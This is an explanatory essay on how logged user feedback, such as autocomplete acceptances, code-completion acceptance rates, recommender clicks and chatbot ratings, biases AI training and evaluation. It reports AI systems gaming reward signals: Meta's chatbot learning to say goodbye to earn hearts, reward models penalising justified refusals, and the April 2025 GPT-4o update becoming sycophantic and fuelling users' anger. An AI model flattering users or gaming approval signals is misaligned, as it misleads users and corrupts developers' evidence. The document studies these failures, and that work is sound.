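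In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, the people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had written unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so new information alone doesn't explain the shift.

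The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them straight afterwards made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured only short-term effects, and their assistants were biased on purpose, so half a point is not an estimate of an ordinary email assistant's effect.

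Roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so the comparison with the control group is not fully random. This is still the most awkward finding for a developer who logs accepted text, because the log would have contained none from these participants, and the developer would probably have treated everything they wrote as their own unprompted opinion.

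An earlier experiment produced similar results and recorded in detail how people wrote. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

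In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,291 of those sessions. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their essay from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with a positive one wrote more about global connections. The topics of the suggestions also predicted what people wrote in their own words, though this could be partly because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence that the suggestions influenced the writing, because people were assigned an assistant at random.

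Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Many accepted a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it, but others gave reasons that had little to do with its content, such as admiring the prose or finding it easier to judge a sentence than to write one. One participant thought of suggestions as "more like a default". Another read the first few, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing tab to accept suggestions without reading to the end. A third had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". One disagreed with the assistant but accepted some of its text to see how the tool worked and how to delete the text.

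### Accepted text as evidence of preference

All these acceptances look the same in a log. Wang and colleagues' model of implicit feedback treats copying an answer as proof that the user liked it, so it would count every acceptance as approval.

One experiment shows how much acceptance depends on the interface. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a university data science course write a short proposal. GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggested revisions for each proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. The main comparison covered 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write down why.

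| | Accept or reject only | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| All suggestions accepted (average of the two) | 73% | about 64% |
| Sound suggestions among those accepted | 55% | 68% |

The last two rows follow from the first two, because each student received equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions. Requiring a reason lowered the overall acceptance rate by about nine percentage points but improved the students' choices. A developer that compared the two designs by acceptance rate would pick the worse one. If it then trained a reward model on the simpler design's data, 45% of the examples marked as good would be flawed. The researchers chose the flaws and their number, so these exact shares won't carry over to a commercial product.

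Even when people read a suggestion carefully, accepting it shows only that it was good enough to keep at that moment. It doesn't show that they preferred it to what they would have written themselves, which they may never have considered. This matters when suggestions favour one group's habits. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. A developer that learned Indian users' preferences from text written with these suggestions would infer a stronger preference for Western styles than the users had shown on their own, and might then suggest those styles more often. Most of the studies that *Technohybridism* reviews cover single sessions or limited samples, so they don't establish whether this feedback loop grows over time.

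### Code completion and the acceptance rate

Code completion tools suggest the next piece of a program as someone types. Their developers often judge them by the *acceptance rate*, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) reported a rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot. The tool's developer controls the number shown, because it decides when to show a suggestion.

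Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described in September 2025 how it had trained its completion model, Tab, to make that decision. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

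0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion when it estimates a lower chance. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of suggestions and for jumps to other places in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

If 28% is a relative increase, which fits the post's chart of percentage improvements, the total number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of

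0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, assuming the same amount of coding. The post doesn't give the old acceptance rate. If it was 30%, users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed and passed over 700. The new model would have shown 790, of which users would have accepted about 303 and passed over 487. Programmers would then have seen 30% fewer unwanted suggestions, which is an improvement if those interrupt their work. But the 28% figure alone could make the new model seem much more helpful, when the number of times it helped had hardly changed.

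A developer can also raise the acceptance rate while making the tool less useful. Suppose a model has 1,000 opportunities to make a suggestion. Its suggestion has a 10% chance of acceptance in 500 of them, a 40% chance in 300, and an 80% chance in 200.

| Rule for showing a suggestion | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| Chance above 25% | 500 | 280 | 56% |
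| Chance above 50% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The model writes the same code in all three rows. The acceptance rate more than doubles while the number of accepted suggestions falls by half.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found signs of this trade-off in randomised tests reported in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026). A filter that hid suggestions users were likely to reject raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but each of these tests had fewer than 300 users and the falls were not statistically significant. In a larger test with about 3,500 users, a second model decided whether to generate a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%. Both changes were significant.

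That second model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in users' behaviour, which created more occasions for a completion. No one could have predicted this from past logs, because they recorded how people behaved under the old rule.

Filtering also removes data that the developer needs later. Nobody can accept or reject a hidden suggestion, so the log doesn't show whether the filter was right to hide it. JetBrains has to turn off its existing filters to collect unbiased training data for new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse for users, which limits how much data JetBrains can collect. Cursor is constrained too, because its training method needs reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore sends users a new version and collects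 their responses every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The case for the acceptance rate is that it correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel, as de Moor and colleagues note. But this evidence comes from users of a single product, GitHub Copilot, and a new display rule that raises the rate may not raise productivity.

Some companies have changed how they count accepted suggestions. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the usual acceptance rate misleading because users can delete or rewrite what they accept. It counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user then changes less than half of it, and by that measure users accepted 49.1% of suggestions. This improves the numerator, but the denominator still depends on how many suggestions the service shows.

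GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. This count can favour long suggestions instead, and GitHub reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments. It added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

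JetBrains' main measure is the share of all code that comes from completions, which does not rise just because the tool shows fewer suggestions. The measure can still reward wordy code, so it works better alongside the acceptance rate than in place of it.

### Searches made by AI products

In all these cases, a person at least pressed a key. Some AI products now run searches themselves, including Google's AI Mode (its conversational search) and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in its search results). If Google counted those searches as human interest, its AI could make a topic seem popular by searching for it.

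Google Trends, the public tool that shows how the popularity of searches changes, leaves out searches made by Google's own products. Google's list of filtered searches includes the internal searches of AI Mode and AI Overviews. Since its own systems issue these searches, Google should be able to label them at the source without guessing from patterns of behaviour.

Automated searches from outside Google are harder to identify. Another company's AI agent may use an ordinary browser on someone's behalf, and Google would then have to recognise it by its behaviour. Google says it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity, including automated searches, but that some may remain. It deliberately keeps some irregular searches in Trends, because removing them would help the people responsible work out that Google had identified them.

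The filter also can't remove AI's influence on searches that people make themselves. If someone reads an AI Overview about a drug and then looks up a side effect it mentioned, Trends counts that search. Trends also counts searches that people accept from autocomplete, and Google's list of exclusions has no entry for them.

A filter also cannot restore searches that people no longer make because an AI answer was enough. These missing searches affect the figures for other topics too, because Trends divides each count by the total number of searches in the same place and period. Suppose 100 of 10,000 searches concern flu, a share of 1%. If AI answers then replace 2,000 searches on other subjects, the same 100 flu searches become 1.25% of the total. Trends would show a 25% rise in relative interest in flu, although the number of flu searches had not changed.

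## Recommender metrics and the choice of what users see

On a service that chooses the content itself, such as an app that plays one video after another, a recommender selects and ranks what each person sees. People can react only to what it shows them, so clicks and watch time depend on the ranking as well as on the users. People have more freedom with a search box, where they can ignore the suggestions and type something else.

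### Clicks, click rates and exposure

Suppose a recommender shows video A to 9,000 people, of whom 900 click, and video B to 1,000 others, of whom 120 click. A gets more clicks, but its click rate is 10%, compared with 12% for B. If the developer trains the next recommender on raw click counts, that recommender will learn to show A more often than B, largely because the previous one did.

Click rates correct for how many people saw each video, but not for which people saw it. Suppose half the audience are fans of B's genre and the recommender showed B mostly to them:

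| | Saw A | Clicked A | Saw B | Clicked B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 fans | 4,100 | 410 | 900 | 117 |
| 5,000 others | 4,900 | 490 | 100 | 3 |

The totals are the same as before. Fans click B 13% of the time, other people click it only 3% of the time, and both groups click A 10% of the time. If everyone saw A, about 1,000 people would click. If everyone saw B, about 650 fans and 150 others would click, or 800 in total. A is more popular with the whole audience, and B's higher click rate came from the recommender's choice of viewers.

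### Weighting feedback by the chance of exposure

*Inverse-propensity weighting* makes this correction in general. The *propensity* is the chance that the log contains a particular user's reaction to a particular item. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted the method from medical and survey statistics, where researchers also have to estimate results for people they did not observe. The formula is

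estimate = (1 / (*U* × *I*)) × Σ *d*(*u*, *i*) / *p*(*u*, *i*)

Here *U* is the number of users and *I* the number of items. The sum covers only the pairs of user *u* and item *i* in the log. The quantity *d* is whatever the developer wants to average, such as clicks or the error of a predicted rating, and *p* is the propensity.

In the example, a fan had an 18% chance of seeing B, so each fan's click counts as 1/0.18, or about 5.6 clicks. Everyone else had a 2% chance, so each of their clicks counts as 50. The weighted total is 117/0.18 + 3/0.02 = 800, which matches the earlier estimate. The method works because a pair with propensity *p* enters the log a fraction *p* of the time and then counts 1/*p* times, so on average it counts once, as it would in a complete log.

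Schnabel and colleagues tested this on film ratings. They used an algorithm to fill in the missing ratings, treated the result as the truth, and then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

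The method also helped with real data from Yahoo, where people rated songs they chose themselves and some also rated ten songs picked at random. Weighting the self-chosen ratings during training cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

### Where the weights fail

If the recommender never shows an item to some group of users, their propensity is zero and the formula has nothing to weight. No amount of logged data can show whether they would have liked it. Very small propensities cause a milder version of the problem. In the example, three clicks from people who aren't fans contribute 150 to B's total of 800. If they had happened to click six times, the estimate would have been 950. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *U* × *I* often makes the estimate less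 variable, but introduces a small bias.

The developer also has to know the propensities. If it records a 5% chance of exposure when the real chance was 10%, each reaction gets twice the weight it should. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) described estimating exposure propensities as an open problem. Companies don't always know how likely their own systems were to show an item. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its recommender partly on reactions to videos chosen by an older multi-stage system. According to its *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), that system is so complex that Kuaishou cannot obtain the probabilities. The company instead uses the new model's probability of choosing the video, which in effect leaves those reactions unweighted.

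Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting never did worse than ignoring selection bias, even with poor estimates of the propensities. But they made the estimates poor by using less data, while keeping the correct assumption that exposure depended only on the rating. The result is therefore more reassuring about noisy estimates than about wrong assumptions about exposure. For the Yahoo songs, they also needed a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs to estimate the propensities.

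Weighting also can't correct for changes in users' tastes. If months of recommendations have made someone fond of celebrity gossip, the formula can estimate how often they would click on gossip now, but not what they would have wanted if the recommender had shown them something else.

### Simulations of recommenders trained on their own output

A recommender can make users' tastes appear to change even when they don't. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes over 100 steps, with ten new items arriving at each step. At every step, each user picks one item they have not picked before. On average, users know 98% of an item's value to them before choosing. They multiply this known value by a weight for the item's place in the list and pick the item with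 the highest result. The weight for place *n* is *n*^−0.8, so for a user to pick the tenth item over the first, its known value must be more than six times as high.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. They measured the similarity of two users' behaviour as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. When they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, every recommender except the random one kept making users more alike, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess similarity to their nearest neighbour.

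The simulation holds tastes fixed, so all the excess similarity came from exposure. A developer with only the logs could easily conclude that people's tastes were converging. The simulation's main weakness is that users must always choose something, so they cannot leave when the recommendations are poor.

The popularity of individual items can be misleading too. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated a recommender that learned from choices it had influenced. An item's popularity varied widely from run to run, as the recommender's errors fed back into the data. A real platform has only one run, so its operator can't tell from the totals how much of an item's success came from chance early on.

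The same logs can bias the choice of the next recommender. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on past behaviour favours systems similar to the one that shaped the behaviour. For example, the research site MovieLens recommends films by finding patterns in many users' past behaviour, so similar recommenders will probably do well on its public datasets. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites evidence for this from Jadidinejad and colleagues, who started from a dataset in which users had seen random items. They found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on the feedback it had collected.

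In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could reduce the excess similarity and give users more of what they valued. They advise companies at least to log information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour, so that better corrections can be made later.

### When the recommender can change its users

Krueger and colleagues dropped the assumption of fixed tastes. Their toy news service has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network predicts which type of article they will click. The service draws its top article from those predictions, and the user then clicks according to their interests. If *x* is the user's type and *a* the type of the top article, two things change afterwards:

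loyalty(*x*) increases by 0.03 × interest(*x*, *a*)

interest(*x*, *a*) increases by 0.003

In the simulation, people become more loyal if the top article interests them and less loyal if it puts them off. Seeing a topic always makes a user type more interested in it, and the simulation then rescales that type's interests so that the others fall.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 of these networks at a time, each with its own copy of the audience. In half the experiments they added *population-based training*, which replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth every ten steps. With this training, the networks became accurate sooner, but their audiences and those audiences' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The simulated audience usually ended up as a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

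The rules guarantee some change in the audience, so the finding is that selecting for accuracy increased that change. A network scored better if its users had become easier to predict, and the selection step copied high-scoring networks regardless of why they scored well. The extra change appeared only among networks that were more than 60% accurate. It also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

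To isolate the cause, the researchers built two much simpler "unit tests" in which a learner could gain by changing its future inputs. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later.

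The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. The learner's objective counts only the present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a sign that it has learned to benefit from changing its future situation.

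Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Population-based training often failed them, especially with large populations and frequent copying. Another outer layer of training, which rewarded the total over several steps, also failed. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs without any outer layer. It usually repeats its last move, so the rewards it receives are mostly 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, and it can estimate that cooperating is at least as good. It failed only when the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and starting position. Without them, it always learned to defect.

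Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefits from any change it makes. In the unit tests this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped all the Q-learning failures. In the news simulation, however, it did not noticeably reduce the change in the audience. They think this was because the audiences drifted apart, so a network that suited one no longer suited the next.

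A company that tests several recommenders and keeps the one with the best engagement also selects on results, much as population-based training does. The toy service cannot show how strong the effect would be in a real product, but it shows that a developer can introduce the problem without changing the metric.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

One of China's largest short-video apps may have accidentally changed its recommender while trying to help people sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a randomised experiment on the app from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once they had received one of the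 videos.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. During the campaign the first group spent 2.18% more time on the app in total and 14.75% more time between 1 and 5 a.m. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

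The boost directly changed roughly one in 20,000 of the videos the whole group received. People receive about 400 videos a day, so one boosted video is 0.25% of a day's recommendations, and the boost gave a reminder to only about 16% of the group, once in eight days.

The effect on those who received the video must therefore have been large. Luo and colleagues estimate that recipients' night use rose by 93%, but this is relative to the average for all users, including the third of the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign. Excluding those people reduces the increase to about 60%. The true increase is probably lower still, because heavy night users had more chances to receive a reminder. Even so, this is a remarkable effect for one video lasting less than 30 seconds.

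Their explanation is that the video taught the recommender something. Before the campaign, the system underestimated some people's interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to discover its mistake. They assume that the platform changes its recommendations only when new evidence moves its estimate by more than some threshold. If *m* is the current estimate of someone's interest, *θ* the true interest and *w* the weight of the new evidence, the system updates when

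*w* × |*θ* − *m*| > threshold

Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true interest is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Routine behaviour with a weight of 0.1 would move the estimate by only 0.04, too little to trigger an update. A response to a video the system would not normally have shown might have a weight of 0.5 and move the estimate by 0.2, which is enough. The 0.25% figure includes only the boosted video, but a new estimate of someone's tastes can affect all the videos that follow.

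The feed's content gives this explanation some support. For eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the treated group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. People also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better choices within categories. Livestream viewing, which this recommender does not control, did not change.

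But Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender updating its estimates. The feed also changed little for such a large rise in night use. Gaming, the category that gained most, went from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommendations. The late-night use could also have come first, with people staying up for some other reason and then watching the kinds of video that are popular at night. Luo and colleagues predicted the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also cannot fully rule out that the celebrities worked as advertising for the app.

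Because assignment was random, it is clear that the campaign raised usage, whichever explanation is right. The true effect may be larger than measured, because the recommender pools data across users and may have applied some of what it learned from the treated users to the control group. The campaign was meant to get users to sleep, but it succeeded by the platform's central business metric, engagement. The experiment did not measure whether users were happier or better rested.

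### The case for training on platform feedback

Developers still have good reasons to use this feedback. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that a reward model only predicts what people like, so a recommender can learn to exploit its mistakes. Scoring new recommendations with a reward model also takes so much computing that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users. Real reactions come from every user and need no extra model.

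Kuaishou built its reward mainly from playing time. Since people spend longer on long videos, the company compares each viewing with the same person's history of videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings count as positive examples, an explicit "dislike" counts as a negative one, and the rest are not used in training. Kuaishou tested this reward against a reward model on its main app and on a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. The figures are changes from the previous recommender, OneRec-V1.

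| Metric | Main app, reward model | Main app, user signals | Lite, reward model | Lite, user signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.798% | +4.008% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +11.284% | +3.958% |

Watch time rose slightly more with user signals than with the reward model on the main app, but much less on Lite. Time in the app, which Kuaishou considers the most important metric, rose more with user signals on both. The reward model did far better on likes and comments, because it combines several goals while the user signals come mainly from playing time. The differences in time are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the results don't include margins of error.

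All these metrics come from the platform that supplied the training signal. A recommender trained on playing time should score well on time spent in the app, whether or not people are more satisfied. The test shows that user signals can improve the numbers Kuaishou wants to improve. To show that these signals reflect people's preferences better than a reward model does, the company would need a measurement from outside the app's logs.

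A related test at Kuaishou shows how much the results of training depend on what users were shown. The company trained two versions of OneRec with the same reward and about the same number of examples. One learned only from reactions to videos the older system chose, and the other also learned from reactions to videos OneRec chose. On the main app, the first version reduced comments by 5.0% and videos viewed by 0.9%, while the second raised comments by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%.

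Improving these metrics can also reduce what the company learns later. In a separate test, Kuaishou let OneRec-V2 handle all recommendations for 1% of users. Likes rose by 15% on the main app and 13% on Lite, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 45% and 37%. Fewer views mean fewer reactions to those videos, so Kuaishou could have less evidence of whether people like them when it builds its next recommender.

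## Ratings and usage signals that train chatbots and coding assistants

A chatbot trained on ratings writes its own answers, whereas a recommender trained on clicks can only choose among existing videos. The chatbot can therefore learn any wording, length or tone that draws a good rating, including ones its developer never thought of.

Ratings can mislead the developer in two ways. People may sincerely approve of an answer that serves them badly, for example because it flatters them. Or they may judge answers well while the product records their judgments badly, because a button is poorly placed or the log attaches a click to the wrong message or leaves out some events. Suppose the developer instead asked the same people about every answer, one at a time, on a plain form outside the product. Their liking for flattery would still affect the ratings, but errors caused by the button or the log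 would disappear. Developers can fix those errors by repairing the product, but if people sincerely approve of bad answers, developers need some other judge of quality.

### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta uses one kind of user feedback to train its general chatbot, Meta AI. A user can press and hold on an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. About 0.1% of answers get one.

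Meta preferred the heart to the thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. Among new users, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations between users don't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts would keep more users, because someone who already likes the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

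To build the reward model, Meta took a million conversations and over-represented the rare hearts so that 10% of the examples had one. Each example contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. In most of the 900,000 examples labeled 0, the user simply didn't react. Meta then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

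During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta adjusted the chatbot towards that answer. Meta used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, in the same way on their own sets of prompts. It trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3 while varying the weight on the heart reward model. It then gave each version to a random group of users, with at least a million prompts per group.

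| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The strongest version earned 28% more hearts (margin of error 19% to 37%) and said goodbye almost four times as often. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the user typed gibberish, and it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

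People tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly and the chatbot learned to write them. This error comes from the product, which logs the heart on the last message even though the user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. Few people would praise a chatbot for answering "hello" with a farewell if they were rating that reply on a plain form.

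Farewells account for little of the extra hearts, though. If messages with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, a rise in their share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of that increase may reflect a real preference that Meta was right to satisfy. But the reward model distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely reward a refusal. The dislike of refusals is a flaw in approval itself and would remain on the plain form. Meta tried to filter out such examples, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

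Meta's test of the reward model could not have detected the farewells, because it measured only how well the model predicted hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried those versions on users. When Meta trained on the score, users did give more hearts, and a developer that looked only at hearts would have launched the version that repeatedly said goodbye. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations. They preferred the middle version, and suggest rewarding a heart only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness.

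### Late, polite, uneven and moody ratings

Meta's later work on AI characters, the *CharacterFlywheel* project, started with more kinds of signal. The models that predicted replies and thumbs-up looked sound at first because they mostly agreed with the reward model built from trained annotators' choices about which version of the chatbot was better. But Nie and colleagues then found four biases that made these signals unsuitable as a direct reward. They do not report the size of each bias.

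One problem is that ratings come late. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a holiday. The chatbot asks about dates and budget, the user answers, and the chatbot provides an itinerary. Users often leave the question unrated and give the itinerary a thumbs-up. The log then has a 0 for a useful question and a 1 for the answer it made possible, so the reward model learns to favour long answers over questions. Crediting the thumbs-up to the whole conversation would fix this, but it would also reward any bad turns along the way.

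Ratings also cluster at the polite ends of conversations, much as the hearts did. People press thumbs-up when they finish, and the last message is often a "thank you" or "have a good night". Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's flattery. A reward model could therefore learn to score pleasantries highly even if no user had preferred a flattering answer to a frank one.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies greatly between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score well by identifying the task, without evaluating the answer. Suppose half of all ratings concern images and 90% of those are positive, while the other half concern role-play and 50% are positive. A model that always ranks image answers above role-play answers, and guesses when both answers come from the same task, will rank a random liked answer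 above a random disliked one 74% of the time. The 85% that Meta reported for its heart model is therefore less impressive than it looks, since hearts are also more common in certain kinds of conversation. The correlation of 0.95 doesn't have this problem, because every version answered the same prompts.

The last bias is mood carried over from earlier turns. Someone who has been thanking the chatbot for ten minutes will probably rate the next answer well, whatever it contains. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave too much weight to these earlier signs of satisfaction and too little to the latest answer. This bias mixes the two kinds of flaw, since it comes partly from the user, who may judge generously on any form when cheerful, and partly from the product, which collects the rating in the middle of a conversation.

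A related experiment shows that correcting the reward may not be enough. The researchers removed all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the training prompts. The researchers now clean the prompts as well.

Because of these biases and a failed twelfth version, Meta uses the signals only to help rank candidate training examples. Ranking is safer because it can only pick from answers the chatbot already writes, while training directly on the signals can push the chatbot towards new text that happens to score well.

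In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) saw this difference in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They scored answers by a mix of 26 predicted user behaviours. When they trained directly on that score, answers grew from 116 to 253 words in simulated conversations, and the extra text added little. Several methods that learned from ranked pairs of answers avoided this, but one of them collapsed into repeating a filler word.

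### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had less warning when it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with users and flatter them. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on many rewards at once (for correctness, safety, user approval and so on), and the weight it gives each reward determines which has more influence when they conflict. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

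A made-up example shows how this could escape notice. Suppose an answer's total score is a weighted average of its primary reward and users' approval. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| | Approval weight 0 | Approval weight 0.2 | Approval weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

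The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once approval has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher when the developer tests them separately, but the flattering one scores higher when the developer combines them. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before merging them, and each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial.

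The review before launch gave mixed results. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured it. OpenAI gave its users' ratings more weight than its testers' concerns and launched the model.

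The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and on 27 April it concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

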